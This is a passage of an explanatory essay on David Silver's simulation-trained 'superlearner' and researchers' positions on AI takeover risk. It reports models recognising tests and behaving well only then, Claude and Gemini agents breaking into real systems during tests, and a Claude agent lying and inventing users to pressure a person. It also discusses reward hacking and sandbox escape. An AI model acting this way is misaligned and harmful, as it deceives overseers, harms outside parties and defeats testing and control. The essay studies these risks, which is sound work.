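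### Whether good behaviour would carry over

Researchers can use a simulation to predict what an agent will do in the world only if the simulation resembles the world in the ways that affect the agent's behaviour. Sutton expressed doubts about simulators on the Sequoia Capital podcast, where his hosts were Huang and Lin, the partners who had backed Ineffable. He gave other people's minds as an example of something no synthetic data could capture. That is awkward for Silver's argument, because Silver wants to observe how an agent treats other minds.

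Engineers have ways to deal with inaccurate simulations. In 2019 OpenAI taught a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube entirely in simulation. Its researchers varied the friction, the size of the cube and many other properties, so that real conditions would fall within the range the program had trained on. The hand could then solve a real cube, though it succeeded on the hardest scrambles only about 20 percent of the time. Ineffable's job title "Simulated Universes" suggests that the company may also want to use many simulated worlds rather than one.

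Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, told Huang and Lin that the makers of self-driving cars must have repeatedly found errors on real roads and then fixed the simulator. That works when early errors do little or no harm, as when a robot hand drops a cube. But a superintelligence that turns out to treat people differently from simulated agents might not leave its makers a chance to fix the simulator.

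The agent would also keep changing. In January Kahn reported, citing a person familiar with Silver's thinking, that Silver wanted "an endlessly learning superintelligence". Tests in simulation apply to the agent as it was when it left the simulation. If it keeps learning for five years after that, it will have become a different agent. Ineffable could stop it from learning, but then it would no longer be a superlearner.

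### Agents that recognise a test

In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years' experience in AI argues that language models now understand their circumstances so well that people are losing the ability to test them. Researchers can give a model a fake chance to misbehave, but the model will detect the trick and "still behave nicely".

Passing a test is much weaker evidence that an agent is kind if selfish agents can recognise the test. Suppose researchers think a new agent is equally likely to be kind or selfish, and that kind agents pass 95 percent of the time. If selfish agents don't recognise the test and pass only 10 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability that the agent is kind from 50 percent to about 90 percent. If they do recognise it and pass 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability only to about 51 percent.

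Silver's agents would have an advantage over language models in these tests. Language models are trained on text that describes AI tests, but an agent trained entirely in a simulated valley would have no information about anything outside it. For a while, its behaviour would be about as free of pretence as an agent's can be.

An agent that learns enough might work out that it is in a simulation. Huang and Lin imagine a superlearner that derives the laws of physics from first principles. In a simulation, it would derive the simulator's laws, and if it was good enough at physics, it might realise that a computer was running them. Even an agent that never suspected this could change its behaviour once it was outside the simulation, because it could discover that its old reasons for trading with weaker neighbours no longer applied.

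### Rare situations

Simulation is well suited to events that are rare but foreseeable. If an emergency happens once in a million days, researchers can start a million simulated days with that emergency. Airlines use simulators this way to train pilots for engine failures. But designers have to know what to include. In 2019, after two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing acknowledged that it had needed to correct the plane's simulator software, which couldn't reproduce some flight conditions.

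The most important rare situation is one in which an AI has a real opportunity to take control from people. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety, expects most problems to show up in advance. But in a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he still saw some risk that good behaviour would fail to generalise when AI became powerful enough to take over. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is less reassured. According to Reed's summary of a June 2026 interview, Irving thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but sees no compelling evidence that they will still work when AI goes from human-level to superhuman.

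Researchers could get some of that evidence by letting an agent gain complete power over a simulated society and seeing what it did. Bad behavior would give them an excellent reason to stop, but even if the agent behaved well, they would still be relying on it to treat real people as it had treated the simulated inhabitants.

### When models treated the real world as a test

In 2026, several AI models reached real computer systems during tests. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment. Google's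 Gemini also entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

Anthropic's models carried conduct that might have been acceptable in a simulation into a setting where it did harm. People usually worry about a different problem, that an agent will behave well in a test and badly in the world. A superlearner could be much more prone to carrying over such conduct, because it would have spent all its time in simulations. If researchers had restarted the simulation whenever something went badly wrong, the agent might never have had to deal with permanent damage.

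Telling the agent that it had left the simulation might not be enough. The UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce the rate of attacks, although when testers asked it separately, the model often said that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much they had improved.

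These models all learned from human text, so they are only indirect evidence about Silver's agents. The testers' mistake is more relevant, because Ineffable would depend on its own engineers to keep a simulation closed. A closed simulation also limits only what an agent has done so far. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) summarises the alignment researcher's view that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that left people very little chance of controlling it.

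### Whether to leave out human data

Training without human data could remove one source of danger. Language models are trained on text about scams, blackmail and fictional machines that turn on their makers. A superlearner would start without this material. If it began to deceive other agents, researchers would know that it had learned this from experience, and could search its training for when and why.

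However, an agent doesn't need people to teach it deceit. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus, which had learned only by playing against copies of itself, beat professional players, and it bluffed. Bluffing helps a player win more with good hands. When a player bets the size of the pot, the opponent risks one unit to win two, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. If the player is known to bluff less often than that, opponents will fold when the player has a good hand. Any world in which agents compete and have secrets is likely to reward some deceit.

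Sriramagiri and fellow investors at EQT Ventures point out, as encouragement, that evolution produced intelligence without an earlier intelligence to imitate. But evolution also produced male lions that kill their rivals' cubs, and parents that die to protect their young. Learning from scratch can lead to either kind of behavior, depending on what the environment rewards.

Human norms are harder for an agent to rediscover than deceit. An agent might learn from repeated dealings with others that keeping promises benefits it. It is much less likely to work out alone that a diary is private, or that a patient may refuse a treatment that would save their life. These norms depend on human history and on what people happen to care about, and human writing is full of them. In his critique of the 2025 proposal, Byrnes wrote that language models usually seem kind because they imitate such writing.

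Human language also helps people supervise AI. If superlearners invented a language of their own, a researcher might see one agent give food to another and not know whether it was a gift or a bribe. Silver's safety argument depends on watching how agents treat one another, which would be harder to understand if the agents learned without human data.

Byrnes thinks the goal is plausible. In *Foom & Doom 2: Technical alignment is hard*, he expects future AI to be able to invent language, science and technology from scratch, as human societies did.

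Leaving out human data probably makes safety harder overall, because an agent would still learn deceit from competition but would not learn most human norms from its world. Reinforcement learning doesn't require excluding human data. Sutton, who has argued for decades against relying on human knowledge, told Huang and Lin that there is "nothing wrong with prior knowledge" and that it and learning "should be friends".

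Ineffable can't keep human data out of training forever, because a system that is supposed to design medicines for people will have to learn what people want, in a language they understand. Unlike a language model, Silver's superlearner would learn about human norms only once it was already very capable, and perhaps capable enough to ignore them.

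## Where these positions stand between alarm and dismissal

Silver is trying to build a superintelligence that never stops learning. Some researchers who know his methods well think nobody should build one yet, and others think there is nothing to fear. Hassabis, Legg and Silver hold views between these two.

### The case for alarm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Its researchers write in MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) that if people build it with anything like today's methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They argue in four steps:

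1. AI will not stop at human ability.
2. A superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals.
3. Those goals are very likely to be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

Some of their evidence for the first step comes from Silver's own work. AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, started out knowing nothing about Go and played better than any human after three days. They also point out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, while evolution couldn't enlarge the human brain much further without making birth or walking harder.

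Go has exact rules and a perfect measure of success, so those three days are weak evidence of how fast AI would improve at running a company or an army. But the institute's argument needs only the weaker claim that AI won't stay at human level for long, which is hard to dispute.

The conclusion also depends on all four steps being true. Someone who gives each step an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should put the chance of disaster at 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. They would have to give each step just over 84 percent to think disaster more likely than not. So a person can think every step is likely and still not expect extinction. That person would still have little reason to oppose a halt, since 41 percent is far more risk than people accept from an aeroplane or a medicine.

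Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human ratings, opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless*. By a takeover he means that AI systems would be in charge on Earth, as humans are now, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of this happening within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

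In an interview that Patel published a week later, Christiano said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly higher than 10 percent if developers went full speed ahead. These estimates are consistent, because a 50 percent risk over three years works out to about 21 percent a year if the yearly risk stays the same, and the lower figure allows for the chance that developers take precautions and slow down.

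He worries that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for really helping people, as Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'*. He thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking should help for the next few generations of models. But he told Patel that no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

Christiano's proposal is narrower than the institute's halt. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants the laboratories to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which could take six to 12 months. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. If a laboratory stopped because its AI was going wrong, a thief who had its methods could carry on, so each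 improvement it can't protect makes it harder to stop later.

This partly answers Hassabis, who has said that a pause by one company or country would be no use. If rivals depend on methods they copy or steal from the leaders, a pause by the leaders slows the rivals too. A pause works less well against a company such as Google, which can invent its own methods and could use the time to catch up. Christiano admits that few people share his view.

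### The case for dismissal

Yann LeCun, who now runs AMI Labs, isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). At a meeting in Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He argued that AI improves gradually, in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system can't suddenly appear. He said that outside mathematics and software, current systems only reproduce what people already know. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jets.

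The claim about gradual progress is the best of these. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, engineers have a good chance of finding its faults while they are still small. But LeCun's two exceptions are a serious problem for his argument, because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. A system that was original only in those fields could speed up the development of its successors, and progress might then stop being gradual. One reason Christiano gives for his alarm is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

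The comparison with jets supports stricter rules than LeCun seems to want. Airliners are safe partly because investigators study every crash and partly because regulators can block unsafe designs. Amodei wants an agency that can block unsafe AI in the same way. LeCun, who opposes slowing down, calls Amodei "deluded".

LeCun and Christiano also draw opposite lessons from the incidents in which AI agents broke into real systems. LeCun says the agents did what people had asked, and that "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". A sandbox is a closed environment for running software safely. Christiano points to the Claude agent in the British test, which lied and invented users to pressure a person who opposed it.

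LeCun is right that better sandboxes would have prevented the harm. But companies sell agents to work on real computers with real people, so they eventually have to let the agents out of the sandbox. People who worry about reward hacking have been warning about agents that do exactly what somebody asked, by any means that works.

Richard Sutton is calm for a different reason. When he won the Turing Award in March 2025, he said that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown", according to BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers "out of line"*. In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he in effect described fear of AI as prejudice. He asked whether AIs were threatening people, said "They don't even exist yet", and wondered whether the threat was a property of AIs or "something we are putting on them, as the other".

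Richard Sutton said at a Toronto conference in 2023 that there was no need to presume that AI with its own goals must be catastrophic, according to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*. In May 2025 he compared calls to pause AI, or to align it with people's goals, to the control of people through tariffs and limits on speech. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people and machines with different goals work together because they all gain.

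Sutton has a point that whoever set the goals of every advanced AI would have enormous influence over everyone else. Fear of outsiders has also often led people to do terrible things. But people who fear foreigners ignore good evidence that humans everywhere have much the same needs and feelings, and nobody has comparable evidence about a mind that engineers have designed from scratch.

Byrnes also objects that people can reason about things that don't exist yet, as Sutton did when he and Silver predicted how future agents would learn, and that strangers are sometimes dangerous. Native Americans in the fifteenth century, for example, would have been right to worry about Europeans, who could have traded peacefully but often gained more by killing them and taking their land.

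The talk about control is also hard to reconcile with Sutton's work. A month earlier, he and Silver had proposed a way for users to correct a misaligned agent. He could reply that their method decentralises alignment, because each user adjusts their own agent. That distinction is fair, but decentralised alignment would leave nobody responsible for an agent whose user wanted it to do harm.

### Sutton's surprising agreement with the institute

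Sutton doesn't think AI will stay under human control. In a September 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that digital intelligence or technologically augmented humans will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now:

1. Nobody governs the whole world, and people don't agree how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

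The institute's researchers would accept most of this. They disagree with Sutton mainly about whether the result would be bad and whether governments can prevent it. Sutton admits that some outcomes could be bad, but he encourages people to think positively about the succession and not to feel "entitlement" to the future. He said people could choose to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud of them.

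Patel replied that kinship isn't enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would want to hand the future to them. Sutton agreed that people should be concerned about the future, and said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. His own argument undermines this humane condition, because a choice is voluntary only if people can refuse, and the argument's fourth step ends with someone else holding the power.

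The weakest part of the argument is the claim that nobody can stop it. Cooperation is difficult without a world government, but countries have still agreed to ban biological weapons and phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

Sutton also expects advanced AI later than Christiano does. In March 2025 he put the chance of human-like intelligence at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040. Christiano thinks there may be a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year unless developers slow down. Someone who expects to wait until 2040 can reasonably want to see what these machines are like before worrying much about them.

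### Why a background in reinforcement learning doesn't settle it

Andrew Barto, Sutton's textbook co-author and fellow Turing Award winner, signed the extinction statement. Sutton thinks people exaggerate the danger it describes.

Sutton and Barto agree on some things. Maruccia reports in *Reinforcement learning pioneers harshly criticize the "unsafe" state of AI development* that when they won the award, both criticised how AI companies were applying their life's work. Sutton has also said that he wouldn't work on military AI. Barto's signature doesn't establish most of his views, but it shows that two people can know the same mathematics equally well and disagree about whether the danger deserves much attention.

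Deep-learning researchers are split in the same way. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Forlini notes that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned. Hinton told the Toronto audience that having a human supervise a much more intelligent system was like asking a five-year-old to supervise a very tough adult. The accuracy of this comparison depends on whether intelligence brings power and whether people can shape a machine's goals, and technical knowledge of learning algorithms doesn't settle either question.

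### The positions compared

In this table, "not stated" means that the person or organisation has no clear public position on record.

| | How serious is the danger? | Is it technically solvable? | Should development slow down? | Who should decide? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis | Serious, but gives no number | Yes, with enough time | Yes, if everyone does | A US standards body, then international standards |
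| Legg | 5 to 50 percent chance of extinction (in 2011) | Co-wrote a plan, without a guarantee | Wants governments to develop ways to slow it | Not stated |
| Silver | Signed the extinction statement | Perhaps, after much more research | Not stated | Not stated |
| Sutton | Overblown, though some outcomes could be bad | Questions whether people should control AI's goals | No | No central authority |
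| Barto | Signed the extinction statement | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| LeCun | Not worried "at all" | Yes, with safety standards | No | Not stated |
| MIRI | Extinction is the expected outcome | Not with present methods | Yes, halt it | Governments |

These positions are hard to rank from alarm to dismissal because those who agree on one question disagree on another. LeCun and Sutton both oppose slowing down, but LeCun expects people to stay in charge and Sutton expects them to be replaced. Hassabis is closer to LeCun on whether engineers can make AI safe, but closer to the institute on whether the world is moving too fast.

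Hassabis mainly emphasizes institutions and time. He wants testers who can examine each new model, rules that apply to every leading company, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown. He says much less about how to build an AI that would deserve to pass the tests. Silver has focused mostly on technical methods. He has proposed a reward that changes with the user's feedback, and then a simulation in which researchers watch how agents behave, but he has said little about what should happen if a competitor uses neither.

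Each man therefore depends on work that the other emphasises. If Silver found a safe design, a company in a hurry could ignore it unless something like Hassabis's standards body made it compulsory. Without a safe design, that body would have to keep blocking models or start approving unsafe ones. Byrnes similarly considers technical plans necessary but not sufficient, because people can ignore them or carry them out badly.

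Legg has worked on technical safety and has also asked for ways to slow AI research. He has written about how rewards fail, co-wrote Google DeepMind's technical safety plan, and signed the July 2026 request.

Secrecy is another point of disagreement. Christiano wants laboratories to guard their algorithms closely, and Hassabis worries about dangerous abilities in models that anyone can download. Sutton told reporters in July 2026 that sharing advanced knowledge reduces the risk of misuse (金, 2026, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*), though he accepted that companies need to protect some of it for a while. Openness helps defenders find faults and stops one company from having all the power. But a defence has to be developed before it can be shared, and for some dangers, such as an engineered virus, that may take much longer than the attack.

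### Why hold the middle position?

Hassabis, Legg and Silver might hold their position simply because they believe the danger is real and people can overcome it. If so, we would expect them to support safety research, be open about what remains unsolved, and want more time as AGI gets closer.

This explanation fits Legg well. It also fits Hassabis fairly well, since he refused to sign the pause letter in 2023 but conditionally supported a pause by 2026, when he expected AGI sooner. Silver is harder to explain this way. He said in 2025 that making his kind of system safe would take an enormous amount of research. The company he then founded has announced its goal, investors and chips, but no safety policy.

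The same belief can lead someone from the middle toward alarm, as it did Christiano. He long expected AI to take off fairly gradually and people to make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). By September 2026 he saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He still hopes for a solution, perhaps one that AI systems find, but no longer trusts that it will come in time.

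Whether to carry on depends on how long a solution will take and how long people have, as well as on whether the problem is solvable. Hassabis now expects AGI in two to three years and says the world isn't giving itself enough time to make it safe. Given those beliefs, he needs a good reason not to join Christiano. His main reason is that a pause wouldn't work unless everyone took part, which is a claim about politics rather than about how safe AI is.

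Experience repairing agents might also explain the optimism. People who work on reinforcement learning often fix a faulty agent by changing the reward and training again, which Byrnes calls "the usual agent debugging loop". If this experience shapes their views, they would expect to correct faults after they appear, and would be more hopeful than people without it.

This experience does seem to have shaped Silver's remedy. His answer to the paperclip problem was that people would become distressed and the system would then change its reward, which is the same routine with the public in place of the programmer. But experience doesn't reliably predict how worried someone is. Barto and Sutton had much the same experience but disagree. Christiano helped to develop one of the most successful ways of correcting agents and now fears a takeover. Victoria Krakovna, Legg's co-author on specification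 gaming, signed the pause letter. LeCun, who has long argued that reinforcement learning should play only a small part in AI, trusts ordinary engineering as much as anyone.

A researcher's career of repairing faults is also poor evidence about a system that could resist repair, because every one of those faults left the researcher able to repair it.

A less flattering explanation is that the middle position suits people who build and sell AI. Warning of extinction makes a leader's company look responsible, and adding that the danger is manageable lets it keep selling. If this is right, the people who hold the middle position would be those with a product to sell, and precautions would weaken when they became expensive.

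Some of the record is consistent with the view that these positions serve commercial interests. Hassabis's support for a pause requires nothing of Google until all its rivals agree, and Google has already weakened several of its promises under competitive pressure. Silver began to recommend testing agents in simulation when he had a company that planned to train them in simulation.

But Legg called AI his number one risk for the century when DeepMind was a year old and had nothing to sell. *Superintelligence FAQ* adds that DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board when it bought the company. A founder who cared only about the price would hardly have asked for that. Barto, a retired professor, signed the same statement as the executives.

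Self-interest also doesn't explain why people in the business disagree so much. LeCun and Sutton both run AI companies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun's AMI Labs is building AI for industry, and Sutton said in July that his for-profit Oak Lab was raising money. Dismissal should suit them even better than the middle position suits Hassabis, because a harmless product doesn't need inspection. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but says that OpenAI should stop improving its algorithms for now. He says he speaks as a private citizen.

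Sutton and LeCun both dismiss the warnings about AI and question the motives of people who make them. Sutton told a Shanghai audience that people who benefit from fear of AI were stoking it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). LeCun says that many people in AI safety have an agenda. He also calls the executives' warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which, if true, suggests that the executives are either bad at marketing or sincerely worried.

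People's self-interest predicts which precautions they will accept better than it predicts how dangerous they think AI is. Hassabis will support tests that apply to every leading company, but he has not offered to stop first. Someone who sincerely believed in the danger might make the same choice in a prisoners' dilemma.
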